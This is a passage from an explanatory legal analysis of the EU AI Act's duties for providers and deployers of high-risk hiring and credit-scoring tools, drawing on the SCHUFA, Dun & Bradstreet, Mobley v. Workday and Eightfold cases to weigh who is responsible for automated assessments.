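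The guidelines may still change, because the European Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary page on the Commission's help desk for the Act, still described them as a draft open for consultation until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, the Commission has said it will adopt them by the end of the year.

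### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer that uses the hiring tool as sold remains its deployer. Choosing a threshold should not change this if the supplier designed the tool to let employers choose one. Adding a feature that infers personality from video might be a substantial modification, which would make the employer the provider under Article 25(1).

Now suppose the employer cancels the tool and has a general-purpose assistant score the 10,000 applications instead. Under the same article, this makes the employer the provider only if the assistant was not already high-risk, which depends on how its supplier presented it. Reading Article 25 together with the draft guidelines gives these likely results:

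| How the supplier presents the assistant | Provider of the ranking system | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises the assistant for ranking CVs, and its terms allow this | The supplier | Meet all of a provider's duties |
| It advertises the assistant for ranking CVs, but its terms forbid this | The supplier, because its marketing contradicts the ban | Meet all of a provider's duties |
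| It consistently limits the assistant to drafting emails, but does not forbid turning it into a high-risk system | The employer | Give the employer documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
| It clearly and consistently forbids turning the assistant into a high-risk system | The employer | Nothing under Article 25(2) |

In the second case, the employer has probably broken its contract, but it is still only a deployer under the Act. In the third, the supplier now has a stronger reason to cooperate, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, made a refusal to cooperate punishable by a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

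The fourth case is the hardest on the employer, which would have to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and design the means of human oversight for a model that it did not train and may not be able to inspect. It would probably have to stop using the assistant to rank applicants. A genuine ban on this use therefore protects the supplier well, but it leaves the design work with a company that may be unable to do it, which dividing the duty was supposed to prevent. The best defence of the rule is that the supplier never offered the assistant for hiring, and the employer could buy a tool whose maker accepts a provider's duties. That defence is weaker if the supplier knows that many customers ignore the ban.

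It is also unclear how much an employer must do to count as changing a system's purpose. A company that builds a scoring process around an assistant may well become a provider. It is less clear that a company becomes one when its recruiter pastes two CVs into the assistant and asks which is better. The European Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 may answer this.

### The postponed dates

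The European Union has postponed the duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to apply. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the date legislators adopted it, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July.

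Systems already on the market are treated much more generously. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A supplier that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell it unchanged in 2030 without the high-risk duties applying to the supplier or to employers that use it. The cut-off was previously 2 August 2026, so the delay also extended this exemption to Annex III systems launched in the following 16 months.

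The effect may be limited, because suppliers update AI tools often and replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. Still, a supplier might put off improving an old tool to keep the exemption.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A council that uses an old system to assess benefit claims will therefore have to arrange oversight by then, while a private employer with an equally old hiring tool may never have to.

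The delay can be criticised for leaving the Act's problems in place. The European Union justified it mainly by the lack of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching rules. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for classification guidelines. Their absence helped to speed up the amending regulation, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. More than 110 EU businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause.

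Legislators clarified what an original provider must hand over to a new one, but they did not change the Annex III list, the Article 6(3) exceptions or the three ways in which a client becomes a provider. An employer that cannot tell today whether its use of an assistant makes it a provider will face the same wording in December 2027. Enforcing the rules without standards would have left many companies unsure how to comply. But the new dates are fixed, so unless legislators postpone them again, the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

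## What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use an assessment

From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool will have to monitor its performance, keep its logs, tell applicants about it and assign suitable people to oversee it. Most of these duties are in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, but they depend on what the provider must first supply.

### What the provider must supply

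Article 13 requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, anything known to make it less accurate, and the risks to people's rights from normal use or foreseeable misuse. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including features that help people interpret the output.

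A supplier must therefore disclose a tool's known limits, whatever its terms of sale. Some disclosures are conditional, such as how the system performs for particular groups, which the provider must report only "when appropriate". A supplier that has never compared its tool's performance for applicants with foreign and domestic degrees might argue that it has nothing appropriate to report. That argument is weak for a hiring tool, because unequal treatment is one of the main risks, but an employer would do well to ask for the figures before buying.

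Under Article 14(4), the provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to relying on it too much, as well as interpret, override and stop it. The Act does not list features that would achieve this. In a hiring tool, they might include:

- Understanding: a warning beside the score when the tool has had trouble reading a scanned CV.
- Doubting: a setting that asks the recruiter for their own rating before it shows the tool's.
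- Interpreting: an account of what lowered a score to 41, and of how much a gap of five points means.
- Reversing: a way to move an applicant forward despite a low score, before the rejection email goes out.
- Stopping: a button that halts a batch and leaves the remaining emails unsent.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a system should also help the person overseeing it decide "if, when and how to intervene". Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that rejects people by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that only suggests which applications to read first.

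The provider may lack some of the information it is supposed to pass on. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The system in the paper extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist for recruiters to choose from. They found that the provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. If the extraction step misreads a date, for example, the recruiter may see only the resulting low score.

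The recruiters in this system also review the shortlist, so they may never look at the applicants left off it, and a wrong score harms those applicants most.

### Duties while the system is in use

The deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system in line with the instructions. It must also assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system, but the Act does not define these requirements or set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to advance an applicant the system rejected arguably lacks authority. Support would naturally include enough time and access to the original application.

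A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. An employer may control very little of the input if applicants upload their CVs straight to the supplier's website. "Representative" makes more sense for a large dataset than for one person's CV, but the relevance requirement should apply to a lender that enters three-year-old income figures.

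The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. An employer that found its tool rejecting women twice as often as equally qualified men would probably have to report the problem and stop using the tool, even in the middle of a recruitment round.

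Organisations must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory rejection could qualify. An employer might then have to report its own unlawful decision. This gives it a reason not to monitor the system closely, although failing to monitor is itself a breach. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

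The 2026 amendments make it somewhat easier to look for bias. Under the new Article 4a, a deployer may in exceptional cases use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the deployer must meet strict conditions on security and deletion. The article does not require anyone to test for bias.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If an applicant complains after eight months, the employer may already have deleted the logs. The logs may also contain little about the review. Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to monitoring, but it specifically requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A hiring tool's log could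 record that someone confirmed 9,000 rejections but not whether they opened any of the files.

Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities and use the provider's information to prepare any impact assessment that data protection law requires. These duties are a minimum in employment, because the Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better.

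### Two rules on training

Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures on "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way. It has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems, so an employer that uses an AI hiring tool already has this duty.

The AI Act originally required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development" of that literacy. The Act now states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, how staff will use the system, and whom they will use it on.

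A Council of the EU document describes the European Commission's 2025 proposal to drop companies' AI literacy obligation and have the Commission and member states promote AI literacy instead. According to a later Council draft, a single rule did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The final text still gives companies a duty, but a weak one. An employer could probably meet it with a sensible course, even if an individual recruiter learned little from it.

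Article 26(2), which legislators left unchanged, requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary competence and training. A recruiter who has attended a course but still cannot tell what a hiring tool's score of 41 means is not fit to oversee the tool. An assistant who only uploads CVs falls under Article 4 but not Article 26(2), while a recruiter who can reverse a rejection falls under both.

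### What assessed persons can find out

Deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, to make or help make decisions about them. Calling a tool "assistive" therefore does not remove the duty. The Act requires the notice to say only that the person is subject to the system, so a sentence in the job advertisement might be enough.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after a decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's website, the right covers decisions that deployers base on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements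 of the decision.

If the employer in the hiring example answered honestly, it would have to tell the applicant something like this: the tool scored your application at 41, our threshold was 50, and a recruiter confirmed the rejection without opening your file. Few employers would want to send that letter, so the right may improve reviews even if few applicants use it.

It is less clear whether the employer must explain why the score was 41. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that view, a score alone is not enough, because the applicant cannot tell whether the tool missed a qualification. But a provider has to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so an employer could owe an explanation that its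 tool cannot supply.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in an opinion piece that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent right in EU data protection law. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right. It may add the most in cases where a person took part in the decision, since it also covers decisions that are not solely automated.

Neither the right to a notice nor the right to an explanation covers a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose scan goes through tumour-detection software will usually have neither right under the Act, while a patient ranked by an emergency triage system will have both. In the European Commission's draft example of a credit agency, if the agency is the deployer and the lender is a third party, Article 86 may not cover the lender's refusal because the lender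 is not a deployer. The borrower would have to argue that the agency's score was itself a decision.

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle a rejected applicant to a ruling on their rejection.

### Impact assessments before first use

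Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a listed system for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. A bank that scores mortgage applicants and a council that uses AI to help decide on benefits must both do this assessment, but a private manufacturer that screens job applicants does not have to.

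The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups it may affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also cover how the organisation implements human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. The organisation can now refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

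According to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use an official questionnaire once the Commission has finalised it. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 27 as narrow because it leaves out employment systems and private education systems that can treat people just as unfairly. It is hard to see why a bank must carry out this assessment for a mortgage applicant when a private employer need not do so for a job applicant. Data protection law may still require the employer to carry out an assessment, but with a different focus.

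### Whether every output needs a review

The Act does not require a person to review every output of a high-risk system. An employer could in principle let a tool reject applicants automatically, provided the people assigned to oversee it monitor it properly and can reverse its decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. Data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions, so an employer that satisfies the AI Act may still need to involve a person in each decision.

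The exception is remote biometric identification, recognising people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system to look for banned supporters, Article 14(5) says it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

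According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the logs to record their separate checks automatically. The rule therefore guarantees two checks but does not ensure that both are careful, because the record would be the same whether two guards studied the images or each pressed "confirm" after a glance.

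Article 14(5) is also good evidence that the rest of the Act does not require a person to verify an output before anyone acts on it, because legislators wrote that requirement for face matches but not for job scores. They may have thought it unrealistic to require two recruiters, or even one, to verify each of 10,000 scores. Applicants therefore depend much more on the oversight measures that the provider chooses.

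### Whether the provider's measures bind the deployer

Those measures help only if the deployer has to carry them out, and legal writers disagree about whether it does. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act imposes only minimal oversight obligations on deployers. On its reading, the duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension when a risk arises. It concludes that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers do not have to implement them. The paper considers this odd because the deployer is closest to what the system does in practice.

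Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate steps to use the system in accordance with those instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to open an application before they confirm a rejection, an employer that lets them skip this step is not following the instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also interprets Article 26(1) as an obligation to adopt technical and organisational measures to ensure that the system is used as instructed.

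Article 26(3) supports the same reading. It leaves deployers free to decide how they use their own staff and resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A deployer can therefore choose who does the work and when, but the wording implies that the deployer will implement the measures. Article 26(3) creates no duty itself, but Article 26(1) does, and it refers to Article 26(3) for how to carry out that duty. Article 27 has a similar implication, since the impact assessment must describe how the deployer implements oversight "according to the instructions for use".

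The sceptical reading is more persuasive for AI agents, which were the paper's main focus. If an agent takes hundreds of actions a minute and its instructions call for a person to follow each one, the deployer could not realistically employ enough people to do so. The deployer need only take "appropriate" measures, and it could argue that an impossible measure is not appropriate. A hiring tool rarely raises this difficulty, because a rejection can usually wait a day for someone to review it.

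So a deployer probably has to implement the measures that the instructions clearly describe. The bigger weakness is that the provider writes the instructions. Suppose one provider instructs employers to have a trained recruiter open every application below the threshold, while another says only that users should exercise appropriate oversight. Batch confirmation would clearly breach the first provider's instructions but perhaps not the second's. The second provider may also find its product easier to sell.

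The Act limits this to some extent, because a provider whose instructions are too vague for effective oversight may itself breach Articles 13 and 14. A supplier could also go too far the other way and protect itself by telling every customer to read all applications in full. But the measures it leaves to deployers must be appropriate for them to implement. A supplier would struggle to argue that this one is, because it would remove the main reason to buy the tool, especially if the supplier advertises the hours it saves.

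### Fines and orders

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a small firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The same limits apply to an original provider that refuses to cooperate with a new provider. The compliance website Agent Liability EU places these fines in the Act's second tier, below those for prohibited practices.

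In the Act as adopted in 2024, this tier covered Article 26 but not Articles 4, 27 or 86. Penalties for breaking the latter three depend on each member state's law, so a bank that ignored the impact assessment could face different consequences in different countries. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

As well as issuing fines, an authority that finds a system presents a risk and breaks the Act can order the company concerned to correct the problem or take the system off the market within 15 working days at most. An employer that loses its tool in the middle of a recruitment round might find that more disruptive than a modest fine.

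### What the employer in the hiring example would need

For a private employer that uses the hiring tool as sold, the main arrangements would look roughly like this:

| Duty | What the employer would need |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | A written procedure that includes each oversight step the supplier describes |
| Assign suitable people | Recruiters who know the job, understand the scores, can reverse a rejection themselves and have time to do so |
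| Check input data | A test that its scanner captures every page of a CV |
| Monitor and suspend | Regular figures on errors and reversals, and a named person who can switch the tool off |
| Keep logs | At least six months of logs, preferably showing which files the recruiter opened |
| Inform people | A notice to applicants, and one to staff and their representatives if the tool also scores internal candidates |
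| Explain decisions | A record of the score, the threshold and the recruiter's reasons |

An employer could fall short of the Act's requirements even if the recruiter who confirms rejections in batches is well trained and has full authority. If the recruiter has four hours to confirm 9,000 rejections, or 1.6 seconds for each, an authority could reasonably find that they lack the "necessary support". It could also find that the employer is not monitoring the tool, because a recruiter who never opens a file will not notice that half the CVs are missing a page. The case against the employer would be strongest if the supplier's instructions required the recruiter to look at individual applications.

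However, batch confirmation is not always a breach. Suppose the recruiter reads the 800 applications just below the threshold and then a random sample of 200 from the rest, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. The recruiter investigates any pattern of errors, rescores the affected applicants and only then confirms the remaining rejections together. If the instructions allow this, the employer has a good argument that its oversight is effective, even though nobody has read 8,000 of the applications. This review may well catch more errors than clicking through all 9,000 files one by one.

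## The case for holding the maker of the assessment responsible

An employer can follow the supplier's instructions, train its recruiter and still reject applicants because of a fault that nobody in its office could have found. Some judges, regulators and claimants therefore focus on the maker of the assessment, the supplier or credit agency whose system produces the score, rather than on the client that uses it. They argue that if clients nearly always follow the score, whoever produces it is in effect making the decision. They also argue that only the maker can correct an error that recurs across thousands of clients.

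Suppose a hiring tool deducts ten points for a two-year career break because it treats the break as a sign of unreliability. If 2,000 employers each tested the tool for 75 hours, they would spend 150,000 hours in total, whereas the supplier could fix the fault for all of them in 1,000 hours. Under Calabresi's test, the supplier is the cheapest cost avoider for this kind of error.

An error in a widely used tool is also worse for the applicant than one recruiter's carelessness. An applicant rejected by a careless recruiter can apply elsewhere and will probably meet a better one, but if the tool unfairly takes ten points off their score, they will lose those points at every employer that uses it.

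### When a score counts as a decision

The first argument succeeded at the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends the estimates to lenders as scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her.

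OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision.

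The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On its effects, the German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role.

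The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If scoring counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the borrower would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and the lender generally would not know. SCHUFA would know, but would have no duty to tell the borrower, because it would not have made an automated decision. The limits in Article 22 would also not apply to the score, even though it had almost entirely determined the outcome.

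Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must be able to contest the decision and obtain human intervention from the organisation that made it. A borrower could therefore ask someone at the credit agency, and not just at the bank, to review the score. But the agency would have to review scores only on request, so most would still reach lenders without anyone there having checked them.

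The CJEU did not decide whether OQ's score was wrong or whether SCHUFA owed her anything. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for the court to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score is a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. On this approach, the same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off and only advice at a bank whose loan officers often lend to such applicants anyway. The agency's duties would depend on lenders' conduct, which it may not be able to see.

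The law firm Bristows says in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But the article may not apply to suppliers of hiring tools. The CJEU case concerned one "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, passing a score to another. A credit agency compiles scores for its own business, whereas the supplier of a hiring tool may process applications only on the employer's instructions. That would make the supplier a "processor", and Article 22 places its duties on controllers, so the automated decision would be the employer's. This argument is weaker if the supplier decides for itself which data to use and for what purpose.

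### What the maker must explain

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The contract would have cost her about €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

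The CJEU held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, she must be able to see which of her data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but giving her an algorithm would not be enough. In the hiring example, a good explanation might be that the tool scored the application at 41 and would have scored it at 53 if it had read the second page of the CV. That is much more useful to an applicant than a formula, but an employer without access to the model usually cannot produce such an explanation.

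The explanation must also describe the procedure actually applied. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain that procedure if the profile it used differed from the one it showed the customer. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret must involve an authority or court, which then balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). SCHUFA could therefore no longer settle OQ's request by answering, as it originally did, that its weights were secret. Together, the two rulings entitle an assessed person to information from the maker, whereas under Article 86 of the AI Act the person makes the request to the deployer.

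### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the main test of the maker's responsibility is a discrimination suit against Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that the company's screening tools disadvantage people like him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations. One employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there.

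The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), it was unclear "what or whose specific use" of the tools was allegedly discriminatory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for job discrimination, then backed him. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC argued, among other things, that Workday functions as an employment agency because it rejects or advances candidates before employers consider them.

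In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday had not recruited him for anyone. But she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because US discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In her view, it does not matter whether an employer delegates the rejection of applicants to a person or to software. Workday's tools allegedly take part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 takes no part in those decisions, so its maker is not the employer's agent.

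The judge asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who knew nothing of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be. This resembles the gap in SCHUFA, where the lender made the final decision but only the agency knew how it had produced the score. An employer can still be liable without intent for "disparate impact", meaning a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, which narrows the gap. An employer also cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring, so under the judge's reasoning both the employer and the supplier can be liable.

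The judge let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended the disparate impact. The judge also dismissed a claim that Workday had helped its customers discriminate, since he had not alleged that any particular employer had discriminated. A US court must accept a claimant's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the judge decided that Mobley's account, if he could prove it, would plausibly make Workday an agent.

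### From one applicant to millions

In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the judge responded by citing Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The software could still take part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone by itself.

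She also held that the applicants could pursue the claim together, however much weight each employer gave to the grades, because they shared the question of whether the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the score counted as a decision because the lender relied on it heavily. Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and it had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. But this ruling was also preliminary, and Mobley had to meet only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar".

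The rulings of 2026 have mostly concerned evidence. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday's contracts prevent it from freely opening their accounts. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are privileged because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A sex discrimination claim was added to the case this year. In June the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

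On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a full class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Workday opposed this in November and also asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority of them there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored them. The March 2027 hearing will cover both requests. So far, the court has not found that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday in fact acted as any employer's agent.

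Workday's best evidence is a comparison drawn from the plaintiffs' declarations. Workday points out that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. This undermines the idea that a string of rejections proves anything about the AI, but the comparison is too crude to show that the features are fair. In 2024, Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, so about 92% of applications led to no offer. If a biased tool cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, nearly all of their applications would fail either way.

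A proper test for age bias would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. The data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include age, so their expert did not analyse it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday has run bias tests but does not have to disclose them. The case could therefore end without the public learning whether the tools treat older people worse.

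### The suit against Eightfold

Another legal argument does not depend on who made the decision. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the claimants rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law regulating companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes the issue as whether AI scoring tools trigger consumer reporting obligations that applicants were never told about.

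Under this law, a reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files on request and investigate disputed information. An employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. These duties apply even though the employer decides whom to hire, so a supplier gains little by saying that its clients make the decisions. An applicant could complain that they never saw the score and had no chance to correct it, without having to prove discrimination.

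Eightfold would be covered only if its assessments are "consumer reports" and it is a "consumer reporting agency". That is easier to argue if a supplier collects information about applicants from other sources than if it only processes the CVs that applicants send to one employer. In October 2026 Mills still described the suit as a test of this theory, so Eightfold's liability remains an allegation.

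Mills also mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. The memo does not bind the court in *Mobley*, but applicants can probably expect less federal support for disparate impact claims than in 2024. A claim under credit-reporting law would not have this problem.

### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers reply that the client makes the decision, since it can ignore the scores and chooses its own threshold. In the hiring example, the employer set the threshold at 50. If it had chosen 40, an applicant with 41 points would have gone through. A supplier with thousands of clients cannot monitor how each of them uses a score, and Workday can cite a ruling that it may not look freely at its customers' data.

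This reply is partly persuasive. A supplier should not answer for a rule that the employer wrote, such as a minimum of three years' experience. The court in *Mobley* accepts this too. Strydom reports that the age claim excludes applicants screened only on criteria that their employer had selected. The SCHUFA test also has the odd effect of increasing a supplier's liability when its clients are careless, because a score becomes more decisive as clients review it less.

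The employer's choice of threshold is a weaker defence for the supplier. Banks presumably choose their own cut-offs for credit scores, and the CJEU still treated the score as a decision. A supplier that designs a tool for employers to set thresholds knows that employers will reject people who score below them. It can test how the tool performs at thresholds of 40, 50 and 60 without monitoring any individual employer.

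The supplier is partly responsible for its lack of access to data, because it writes the standard contract. Employers have good reasons to keep applicants' data private, but a contract could let the supplier run a bias test inside each customer's account and take away only the totals. Without results from across its clients, the supplier loses the advantage that makes it the best party to correct a recurring error. It would be strange to let a supplier avoid responsibility because it chose not to obtain those results.

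### Which facts would decide the hiring example

Suppose a rejected applicant with 41 points sues both the supplier and the employer. These facts would matter most:

| Fact | Points towards the supplier | Points towards the employer |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the low score | The supplier's model took off ten points for a career break | The employer had told the tool to penalise career breaks |
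| Where the fault occurs | Across many clients | Only at this employer, for example because of its scanner |
| How the supplier presented the tool | As a way to reject applicants automatically | As a way to choose which applications to read first |
| What the recruiter usually did | Followed nearly every score, as the supplier expected | Often departed from the scores, and rejected this applicant for other reasons |

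The employer has the records of its settings and of the recruiter's work, while the supplier has the model and perhaps the results from other clients. The applicant has none of this, so a court's rulings on disclosure may matter as much as its view of the law.

Batch confirmation makes the score decisive, which helps the case against the supplier. But the employer chose to confirm in batches, so this alone doesn't settle the dispute, and the supplier's marketing becomes important. According to the order of July 2024, Workday promised on its website to shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A supplier that advertises this has reason to expect that a recruiter might confirm 9,000 rejections without reading them.

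The applicant would also need to know what difference the fault made. Without the ten-point penalty, the score would have been 51, just above the threshold. The applicant would therefore have a good argument that both companies contributed to the rejection, the supplier through the penalty and the employer by acting on the assessment without reading it. An applicant whose score fell from 45 to 35 because of the same fault would have missed the threshold anyway. The supplier could find out what difference the fault made for all 9,000 rejected applicants by correcting the model and scoring them again, but it would need the employer's permission to use the applicants' data.

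## The case against resting responsibility on a human reviewer

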